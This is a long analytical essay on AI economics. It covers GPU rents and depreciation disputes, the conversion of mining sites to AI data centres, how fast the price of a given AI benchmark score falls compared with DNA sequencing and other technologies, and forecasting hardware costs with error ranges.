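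Rents continued to rise through 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and H200 rents 160 percent. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Every chip in the analysis rented for 9 to 143 percent more than it would have if its value had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years.

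The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Another account of the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the rise since January at 54 percent for the H100 and 143 percent for the H200. It also reports that H100 rents were about 23 percent below their January level at one point in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis was reporting steep rises. The two sources may cover different types of rental. Both also have a commercial interest, since SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Ornn, which supplied its data (a16z crypto, *Investing in Ornn*).

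Long leases give some idea of how quickly owners expect chips to lose value. In October 2026, a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. This was only 3 percent less than another quote for a one-year lease. A provider that expected rents to halve every two years should have been willing to accept far less per month for a five-year commitment. But no customer had yet signed at that price, so it is better evidence of what the seller hoped to get than of what the market expected.

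Resale prices suggest a faster loss of value than rents do. Cao and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $32,000 new in 2024 and $18,500 second-hand in March 2026, a loss of 42 percent in about two years. If the price kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach zero four to five years after the chip was bought new.

Cao and colleagues found that an older chip, the V100, launched at $10,000 and cost about $215 after six years and $60 after almost eight. The A100 launched at $12,000 and still sold for $1,900 after almost six years. Companies that wrote these chips down to zero over six years would not have overvalued them much at the end of that period. They might have overvalued them in the middle, but Cao and colleagues have no prices for the first three or four years.

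They also fitted curves to these prices and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The curves are a poor basis for a forecast. The V100 curve gives a price of about $715 after six years, more than three times what Cao and colleagues paid. Extending the A100 curve gives a price of about $5 in May 2028.

### The depreciation dispute

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected useful life. If a company spends $100 billion on servers and assumes they will be worthless after three years, it deducts about $33 billion a year from its profits. Assuming six years lowers the deduction to about $17 billion a year. The total deducted is the same, but the longer life makes profits look higher in the early years.

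In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of exploiting this. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). He expected the practice to inflate Oracle's earnings by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent by 2028 (The Deep Dive, *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*). Burry pointed out that companies were lengthening the assumed lives of their servers while Nvidia was releasing new products every two or three years.

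*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) traces an increase in the useful life that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle assume for their equipment, from three or four years to five or six. But in its annual report for 2024, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. It also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it was retiring early. At around the same time, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

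Cooper doesn't think different useful lives for similar equipment are evidence of manipulation. A useful life is how long a company plans to use the equipment, and a company that plans to sell it early should deduct only the value it expects to lose. For example, a company that buys a $32,000 chip and sells it for $14,000 after three years should deduct $6,000 a year. A company that keeps the same chip for six years until it is worthless should deduct $5,333 a year. The first company uses the chip for half as long, but its yearly deduction is only 12.5 percent higher. Managers also have a reason to choose realistic lives, because they will have to explain the losses if equipment wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than they assumed.

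Even honest estimates can make early profits look too high. US accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, as international rules do when a part is a significant share of the cost. Suppose a $100 million system contains $60 million of chips that last four years and $40 million of other equipment that lasts ten. If the company depreciates them separately, its expense is $19 million a year for the first four years. If it depreciates the whole system over the cost-weighted average life of 6.4 years, the expense is $15.6 million a year. Cooper thinks this is a more serious problem for investors than dishonest estimates.

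Burry's argument from product cycles is weak, because a new chip doesn't by itself make an old one unprofitable. His concern about falling values is more reasonable, because today's rents reflect a shortage of memory and finished servers, and H100s haven't been on the market long enough to show what they will earn in their sixth year. A six-year life seems plausible if a company moves its old chips to easier work, but too long if it needs their electricity for the newest chips. If rents start halving every year, even five years could be slightly too long.

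The amounts at stake have grown since Burry made his estimate. The same five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Some of that money went to buildings, which last much longer than chips. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft has raised the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, but this is not evidence of how long its GPUs will last.

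Payback time matters more than accounting to someone deciding whether to buy chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a new AI data centre can recover its cost in about a year at on-demand rents, with a wide margin of error. Payback is much slower for buyers who pay shortage prices for old hardware. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rents for at most 85,000 yuan a month. Even at the highest rent, the buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, before counting running costs.

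### Turning mining sites into AI data centres

Once Bitcoin mining stops being profitable, a Bitcoin ASIC can only mine a few smaller currencies that use the same hash function. A GPU can move from training to inference, from large models to small ones, or to scientific work. The mining site can outlast both, because its large electricity connection can power other machines.

AI developers will pay a lot for a power connection that is ready now. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a rate of $2.40 per GPU-hour. At that rate, waiting a year for power would mean losing about $1 billion in rent from the 48,000 GB300s that fit in 100 megawatts. In one of the study's cases, raising the value of an idle chip from $1 to $4 an hour triples the effective cost of electricity, from $0.62 to $1.85 per kilowatt-hour. Varying the price of natural gas across its plausible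 range barely changes that cost.

Bitcoin miners are interested in AI because it earns more from the same electricity. In November 2025, a 20 J/TH mining machine earned about $83 per megawatt-hour, while an H100 rented at $2.35 an hour earns about $1,700 per megawatt-hour, or 20 times as much. But the GPU racks for one megawatt cost about $20 million, compared with about $1.6 million for a megawatt of Antminer S9s at their original price. A miner therefore has to borrow heavily or rent space and power to an AI company that brings its own chips.

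In *From ASICs to GPUs*, Philpot says a miner's power contracts, relationships with utilities and experience of running hot, remote sites are all useful in AI. The cooling often isn't, because mining halls generally use air while the latest GPU servers increasingly need liquid. AI sites also need fast networks, near-constant uptime and customers, whereas a miner can plug in ASICs and start earning within days. Philpot puts typical lead times at about nine months for data centre space and six to eighteen months for equipment. He works for Luxor, which serves miners, but by warning about delays he does more than promote conversion.

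Some miners have made the change. IREN, which began as a Bitcoin miner, now supplies AI computing to Microsoft, according to ServerNews. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in a recent quarter instead of the $50.7 billion it had forecast, because some of its infrastructure partners didn't have their data centres ready. Delays like these keep existing connections valuable, but Philpot expects former mining sites to lose much of their advantage as more purpose-built AI data centres open.

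## Comparing AI's falling price with DNA sequencing, batteries and electricity

The price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. On a log scale, this is about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing has fallen since 2001, but only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as sequencing costs fell from 2007 to 2011. The 13-fold figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Another way of measuring AI prices gives a fall of only 1.7-fold a year.

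### The price of a fixed score

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen. They used five benchmarks, listed in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The first three tiers of FrontierMath and a mock version of AIME, an American school competition, test mathematics. The other two benchmarks are Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles.

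Emberson and Roodman's price series tracks the cheapest way they found to reach each score at each point in time. They counted the cost of a whole answer, including all the tokens a model uses while working it out. There are often several ways to reach the same score. For example, a small model that reasons at length may do as well as a larger one with a tight limit on how many tokens it can write.

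The price fell 47 percent a quarter on average, leaving about one thirteenth of the original price after a year (0.53<sup>4</sup> = 0.079). It fell 39 to 43 percent a quarter for the games (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50 to 52 percent a quarter for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year).

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent after adjusting for guessing (81.25 percent of answers correct) for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, which is unusually steep compared with the average of 13-fold.

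### Five price trends on one scale

Emberson and Roodman compared this fall with four older technologies. The table adds log points and halving times to their yearly factors.

| Technology | Period | Fall per year | Log points per year | Halving time | How many times faster AI's price fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for US homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05× | 0.05 | 14 years | 54 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16× | 0.15 | 4.7 years | 18 |
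| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51× | 0.41 | 20 months | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84× | 0.61 | 14 months | 4 |
| AI at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13× | 2.56 | 3.2 months | |

The last column gives ratios of log points. For sequencing, ln 13 / ln 1.84 = 4.2. The same calculation gives 53 for electricity and 17 for batteries. The results differ slightly from the reported ratios because the yearly factors are rounded.

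The comparison covers about three years of prices for AI but 24 to 81 years for the other technologies. A young technology's best years are likely to look impressive beside another technology's long-run average. At 13-fold a year, AI's price would have fallen about 2,200-fold in three years. The cost of sequencing fell about 2 million-fold over the full period measured, and that of computing about 80 billion-fold. AI's price would have to fall at the same rate for almost six years in total to match the decline in sequencing, and for almost ten to match the decline in computing.

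Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the AI trend back to November 2021, which would make it about five years long. But the early part is much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch extrapolated the data before 2023 from the later trend and outside research. It adds that the computing series stops in 2001 and that the electricity series stops in 1973, before the recent growth of solar power.

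### Sequencing's fastest years

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the centres it funds. Its charts include a line for Moore's Law, and in January 2008 the cost of sequencing suddenly began to fall much faster than that line.

The cause was a change in sequencing machines. Until October 2007, NHGRI's figures are for Sanger sequencing, which read DNA in fragments of 500 to 600 bases (the letters of the genetic code). From January 2008, they are for second-generation machines, which read much shorter fragments but read huge numbers of them at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that the most common new machines had to cover the genome 30 times instead of six.

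According to NHGRI figures quoted by Discover, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 850-fold in four years, from $8.9 million in July 2007 to $10,500 in July 2011. The cost per base of raw sequence must have fallen about five times as much, because sequencing each genome by then required reading five times as many bases (30/6 = 5).

| Measure | Fall over four years | Fall per year | Log points per year | How many times faster AI's price fell |
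|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per genome | 850× | 5.4× | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| Cost per base of raw sequence | 4,200× | 8.1× | 2.09 | 1.2 |

AI still leads, but by much less than four times. Its price also fell more than the cost per genome over any three years in this period, because the genome cost fell 850-fold over the whole period, compared with AI's 2,200-fold fall in three years. The result is closer for raw sequence, and AI would fall behind if the cost of raw sequence dropped by less than about half in the remaining year.

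In its best year, the cost of sequencing a genome probably fell faster than AI's average annual rate. If it fell 13-fold that year, it needed to fall only fourfold in each of the other three years to reach the four-year total. NHGRI describes the drop as sudden, so the cost probably fell more than 13-fold in the best year. But AI's price has also fallen faster than its average in some periods.

If Emberson and Roodman's series follows the cost per genome, the four-year burst from 2007 to 2011 also accounts for almost half of the total fall in sequencing costs, measured in log points. In the other 20 years, the cost fell only about 1.5-fold a year, close to the long-run rate for computing.

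Bitcoin mining had a similar burst in 2013 and 2014, when the efficiency of the best machines doubled almost as fast as AI's price has halved. AI's three-year pace is therefore exceptional for an important technology, but other technologies have come close for shorter periods when they had a large backlog of improvements to make.

### A kilowatt-hour and an exam answer

Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that the price of thought combines varied and changing services, while the other series probably follow more uniform products. The difference is greatest for electricity. People use kilowatt-hours to get a result, such as a lit room, and a better light bulb makes that result cheaper without changing the price of a kilowatt-hour. A better AI algorithm reduces the price of an exam answer, so the AI series includes a kind of progress that the electricity series leaves out.

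A unit of computation is AI's closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar of AI hardware buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, an increase of 0.40 log points. At that rate, computation gets cheaper about eight times as fast as electricity did, compared with 54 times as fast for an AI answer.

NHGRI's sequencing costs are not directly comparable with AI prices. NHGRI counts production costs, such as labour, chemicals and machines, and tries to correct for large subsidies, while AI prices include the seller's profit or loss. NHGRI also leaves out quality control and most data analysis, so the cost of a useful medical result may have fallen more slowly than the cost of a genome.

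AI answers also have hidden costs, so the price of AI use will be a poor guide to the cost of finished work until checking becomes cheaper as well. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, argues that the cost of finished work includes repeated attempts, software to run the model, and a person to check the result. If a task costs $1 in AI use and $9 in checking, making the AI part 13 times cheaper lowers the total from $10 to $9.08, a saving of only 9 percent.

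### New scores fall fastest

When a model first reaches a given score, the price of achieving that score falls 66 percent a quarter on average. Two years later it falls 32 percent a quarter.

| Age of the score | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just reached | 66% | 75× | 4.3 |
| Two years old | 32% | 4.7× | 1.5 |

Roodman and Bye describe the later fall as half as fast, which is correct for the percentages, but in log points it is only about a third as fast (1.5/4.3 = 0.35). The price of reaching a two-year-old score still falls 4.7-fold a year. That is 2.5 times as fast as the long-run fall in the cost of sequencing, but slightly slower than the fall in the cost of a genome from 2007 to 2011.

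A company budgeting for AI should therefore consider how demanding its task is. Suppose a model first managed the task two years ago and each run now costs $1. A run a year from now would cost 8 cents at the average rate of decline, but 21 cents at the rate for scores first reached two years ago.

The slowdown was clear in only three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Prices could also fall faster at first because the first model to reach a score is often a large one running at an expensive setting, which leaves developers many easy ways to reduce the cost. Once a small model can do the same job, fewer savings remain.

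### Why estimates of the fall differ

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. They estimated that the cost for models with equal scores fell 5- to 10-fold a year, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

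They found the same contrast between easy and demanding work. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price for the lowest range therefore fell more slowly than the price of DNA sequencing did on average. Their evidence for software engineering was very weak, with only 21 prices from 19 models, and was consistent with no fall in price.

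An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was much higher, at 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the score. It used prices per token, which can mislead when newer models use more tokens per answer. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 to answer a question, while a new one charges $1 and uses 20,000. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of an answer has doubled from 1 cent to 2. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower result. They also used more models and left out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

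Simple comparisons of list prices give intermediate rates. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later, or at least 6.3-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3 in June 2020 with Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price per token fell 600-fold, or 3.9-fold a year, but this doesn't account for the newer model being far better.

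Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the slowest fall, 1.7-fold a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality across all the models on sale and then tracks the price at constant quality. The index used 21,024 list prices and combined scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability.

A small example shows why the methods disagree. Suppose model A scores 50 and costs $1 per task, while model B scores 80 and costs $10. A year later, both are still sold at the same prices, and a new model C scores 80 for $1 per task.

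| Method | Measured fall in price |
|---|---|
| Follow each model's own price | none |
| Cheapest model that scores at least 50 | none |
| Cheapest model that scores at least 80 | 10× |
| Hedonic index of all models on sale | 1.9× |

The first method misses the fall because sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. In Zhu's data, it recorded a fall of only 7 percent a year. The hedonic index includes model C, but it also counts model B, which still costs $10 even though no careful buyer would choose it. Emberson and Roodman's method excludes model B as soon as model C is available. It best suits a buyer who switches every time, while the hedonic index better describes the range of prices on offer.

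The method doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability and found that its price fell only 1.6-fold a year at one level and 2.3-fold at the other. Some models had already passed both levels by January 2025, so the slower fall in the price of older scores probably explains part of the difference. The period also matters, because half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025 when cheap new models arrived, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

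The estimated rate of price decline also depends heavily on the choice of models. Zhu studied 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025 and found that the quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year, or 22-fold when models were weighted by usage. Emberson and Roodman's estimate of 13-fold falls between these two results, but Zhu's sample is small and covers only one year.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year | Log points per year |
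|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token at a fixed score | three years | 9–900× | 2.2–6.8 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest answer at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13× | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at equal scores | 2024–2025 | 5–10× | 1.6–2.3 |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7× | 0.5 |

Zhu's main estimate has a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89 log points, or 1.1- to 2.4-fold a year. Even its upper end is well below the other estimates.

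Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be more useful than the price per token. The attempt failed because the token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. None of the resulting estimates was precise enough to show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version, so it isn't evidence that AI has stopped getting cheaper. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study, too few to test their result.

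### Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in price came from better algorithmic efficiency, which they define as Ho and colleagues did in earlier work.

Gundlach and colleagues first looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the prices of these models fairly close to cost, so falling prices should mostly reflect better technology. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, which halves the computation needed for a given result every 7.6 months. This is about three times as fast as Moore's Law.

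We can use this to split the total fall, taking Epoch AI's 1.49-fold a year for hardware:

| Total fall per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 10× | 48% | 17% | 35% |

The shares are in log points. Algorithms are the largest source in both cases, but competition's contribution is very uncertain. The method assumes that open-weight models improve at the same rate as closed ones and that nobody sells access to them at a loss. If companies have increasingly sold at a loss, the true rate of algorithmic progress is lower than threefold.

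This split helps explain why the price of an AI answer has fallen much faster than the price of computation. Better hardware, better algorithms and smaller profit margins each lower the price of an answer, and their effects multiply.

### Are companies selling below cost?

*AI Token Futures Market* claims that providers with spare capacity have had to sell below marginal cost to win customers. Nils Lehr similarly objects, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, that falling prices may partly reflect growing subsidies, because investors have let AI companies make large losses.

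A subsidy that covered a constant share of the cost wouldn't affect the trend. If the price were always half the cost, both would fall at the same rate. That share has to grow to make progress look faster than it is. The next table assumes that price equalled cost at the start and then fell 13-fold a year for three years.

| Price after three years | True fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| Equal to cost | 13× |
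| Half of cost | 10× |
| One tenth of cost | 6× |

Subsidies could explain AI's whole lead over DNA sequencing's long-run rate of decline only if AI companies were charging about 1/350 of their costs by the end of the period, which is very hard to believe. But charging one tenth of cost would be enough to bring AI's rate roughly level with that of sequencing's fastest four years. Shrinking profit margins affect the trend in the same way as growing subsidies, so competition could account for some of the measured fall even if no company sells at a loss.

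### Training to the test

Developers can train a model on questions similar to those in a benchmark, or on the benchmark questions themselves. A small, cheap model may then reach a score that once required a much more capable one. The price of reaching that score would then fall faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Emberson and Roodman list this as a limitation.

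Zhu's study used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models on its capability scale. Six of the nine that Zhu could test showed a pattern consistent with models having been trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one statistical treatment it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 0.75 to 0.35 log points. Under Zhu's main treatment, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance.

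If the same problem cut Emberson and Roodman's rate by the same proportion, the price of thought would fall about 3.3-fold a year. That is still twice as fast as the price of sequencing fell on average, though slower than it fell in its fastest four years. This estimate is rough because the two studies use different benchmarks and methods.

*AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argues that training to the test can't explain the whole fall in price. The results for games give this view some support. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on mathematics and science, and probably weaker ones to train them on chess puzzles, yet the price of a given score on the games fell at least sevenfold a year.

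### What buyers pay

Few customers get the full benefit of the falling price, because most don't switch every time a cheaper adequate model appears. They may have built software around their current model or need to test a replacement before trusting it. They may also want a better model rather than a cheaper one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over time because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

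The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, a drop of 41 percent, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform (Fortune, 2026). Part of the drop came from businesses shifting away from frontier models, whose share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates the trend. Still, businesses can pay less per token even while list prices for a given capability stay flat, as those prices did in Zhu's index during the first seven months of the year.

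### AI among technologies in general

Emberson and Roodman compared AI with only four technologies, all well known for getting cheaper. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, because most have no long record of prices or performance.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee sorted 97 percent of US patents into technologies and calculated how central each technology's patents were, on average, in the network of patents that cite one another. Earlier research had found that technologies with more central patents tend to improve faster. They used this relationship to estimate how much each technology's performance improves in a year.

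The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical skin treatments, such as hair removal, to 228.8 percent for software that manages computer networks. Most of the fastest-improving technologies were software. The top rate means a 3.3-fold improvement each year if it is ordinary yearly growth, or 9.9-fold if it is compounded continuously. AI's 13-fold fall in price is larger than both.

That doesn't necessarily make AI the fastest-improving technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee estimated long-run performance from patents, while Emberson and Roodman measured three years of prices, which also depend on profit margins. Patents also probably miss a lot of progress in software, because programmers can publish improvements or keep them secret instead. AI's algorithmic progress, at about threefold a year, is more comparable to the patent-based estimates. It would be among the faster technologies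 that Singh, Triulzi and Magee studied, but within the range they found.

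## Turning past trends into forecasts with error ranges

Extending past trends has predicted the cost of many technologies fairly well, but the errors are so large that a single-number forecast is misleading. With three years of data, a reasonable 90 percent range for how much computation a dollar of AI hardware will buy three years from now is about 0.8 to 9 times today's amount. Two well-known sets of forecasts, one for solar power and one for human-level AI, assumed much slower progress than occurred.

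### Two rules for falling costs

The generalised form of Moore's Law applies to any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost today × e<sup>−gt</sup>

Here g is the yearly fall in log points. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, replaces time with cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

cost = a × (cumulative production)<sup>−w</sup>

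Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−w</sup>. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent.

Moore's Law implies that costs fall on schedule whatever anyone does, while Wright's Law implies that a government or company can bring them down sooner by buying more. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, prefer Wright's Law for this reason. Production tends to rise along with research and other efforts that lower costs, and it is easier to measure, so they use it as a proxy for those efforts without claiming that it lowers costs directly.

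Cost records rarely show which rule is right, because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows by r log points a year, Wright's law gives a yearly fall in cost of:

g = w × r

For example, if cumulative production doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by a constant 20 percent a year, the same pattern as Moore's Law. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) checked it against 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured value of w was close to g/r.

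AI chips have the same problem. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computation a dollar buys grows 0.40 log points a year, while installed compute, a proxy for cumulative production, grows 1.19. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a w of about one third, so each doubling of cumulative computing power would come with a 21 percent fall in the price of computation. But three years of steady growth fit this rule and Moore's Law equally well.

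### If spending stopped growing

The rules give different forecasts once growth in production slows. Suppose buyers spent the same amount on AI chips every year from now on. They would still get more computing power each year as chips became cheaper, but the cumulative total would take longer to double each time. With a w of one third, Wright's law implies that after t years a dollar would buy √(1 + 0.8t) times as much computation as today.

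| Years of flat spending | Computation per dollar under Moore's Law | Computation per dollar under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3× | 1.8× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 2.2× |
| 10 | 54× | 3.0× |

The exact numbers are unreliable because they come from a very short record, but they show a problem with a common shortcut in forecasts of AI computing. Forecasters who expect budgets to level off often remove the growth in spending but leave the hardware trend unchanged. This is correct only under Moore's Law, because under Wright's law the hardware trend would slow too.

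Few technologies in the historical data have had a long period of flat or falling production, so there is little evidence to settle the matter. Way and colleagues cite some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology's growth levels off, which would favour Moore's Law.

### Testing the rules on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested the rules by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next. Their data covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products such as beer. Each series had 10 to 39 years of annual production and inflation-adjusted annual costs. For each starting year, they fitted a rule to the earlier data only, forecast the cost in every later year, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

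Nagy and colleagues compared six rules for forecasting costs. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual rather than cumulative production, and two rules that each combined two variables. One of these, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the statistical comparison. An extra variable makes it easier for a rule to fit accidents in past data that don't recur.

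Wright's law did best, and Moore's Law came close behind. Forecasts from all the remaining rules started with a substantial error, and the square root of the logarithmic error then grew at about 2.5 percent a year. For example, the forecast for solar electricity, using data up to 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five. These are average errors, so we should expect the actual cost to fall outside the range fairly often.

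The small advantage of Wright's law is hard to use in practice because the hindcasts used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Using both rules wouldn't help much either. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes one of similar size in the same direction.

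Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the forecasting rules. A forecaster therefore gains more from finding out how erratic a particular technology has been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a formula for the size of the error. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

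log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + shock

The shocks are random and have a standard deviation of K, the technology's yearly volatility. If K is 0.3, a typical shock leaves the cost 35 percent higher or 26 percent lower than it would be with the average change alone.

In this random-walk model, a shock has a permanent effect. Suppose a shortage doubles the price of a chip this year. A forecaster who fitted a trend line to past prices would expect the price to drop back to the line, while one using a random walk would expect it to fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

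To make a forecast, they estimated the average yearly change from the last m changes and extended it from the latest cost. The average depends only on the two ends of the record, because adding up all the yearly changes gives the total change from start to finish. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error (its standard deviation squared) is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, since each year adds K² to the variance. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and any error in that average is repeated in each of the τ forecast years, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that, the trend error contributes more.

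Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many forecasts as possible. This gave 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

They attributed this to correlated shocks. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another good year, so shocks cancel out less often than the simple model assumes. In the corrected model, part of each shock carries over:

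yearly change = average change + new shock + θ × last year's new shock

The variance of the forecast error then becomes:

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

If θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well over all 20 years, although there was some sign that progress more than 11 years ahead was slower than forecast.

The value of θ is less certain than this good match suggests. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors. When they estimated θ from each technology's own history and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The individual estimates are unreliable because the records are short, but 0.63 may also be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the underlying trend.

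### Forecasting AI chips three years ahead

To apply the formula to AI hardware, we need a value for K. Three years of chip prices are too few to estimate it well, so we have to borrow from technologies with longer records. These are some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates:

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost, log points | K |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| DRAM memory | 0.45 | 0.38 |
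| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Technologies that improve quickly tend to improve more erratically. Across all 53 technologies, K, which measures this variability, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log points. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this.

In Epoch AI's data, the computation a dollar buys rose 2.5-fold over eleven quarters, or 0.33 log points a year. We use this rate rather than Epoch's fitted 49 percent a year because the random walk's trend depends only on the first and last values in the record. The relationship between speed and volatility would give a K of 0.27. One of the values for transistors and DRAM is above that and the other is below, so 0.3 is a reasonable choice.

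Extending the trend for three years gives a central forecast of 2.7 times as much computation per dollar. The table shows the ranges around that forecast for a record of three yearly changes, which is about what we have, and for a hypothetical record of thirty yearly changes with the same average growth.

| Record and type of shock | Variance divided by K² | 90 percent range | Chance that a dollar buys less than today |
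|---|---|---|---|
| 3 changes, independent shocks | 6 | 0.8–9.1× | 9% |
| 30 changes, independent shocks | 3.3 | 1.1–6.7× | 3% |
| 3 changes, correlated shocks | 8.7 | 0.6–12× | 13% |
| 30 changes, correlated shocks | 5.3 | 0.9–8.4× | 7% |

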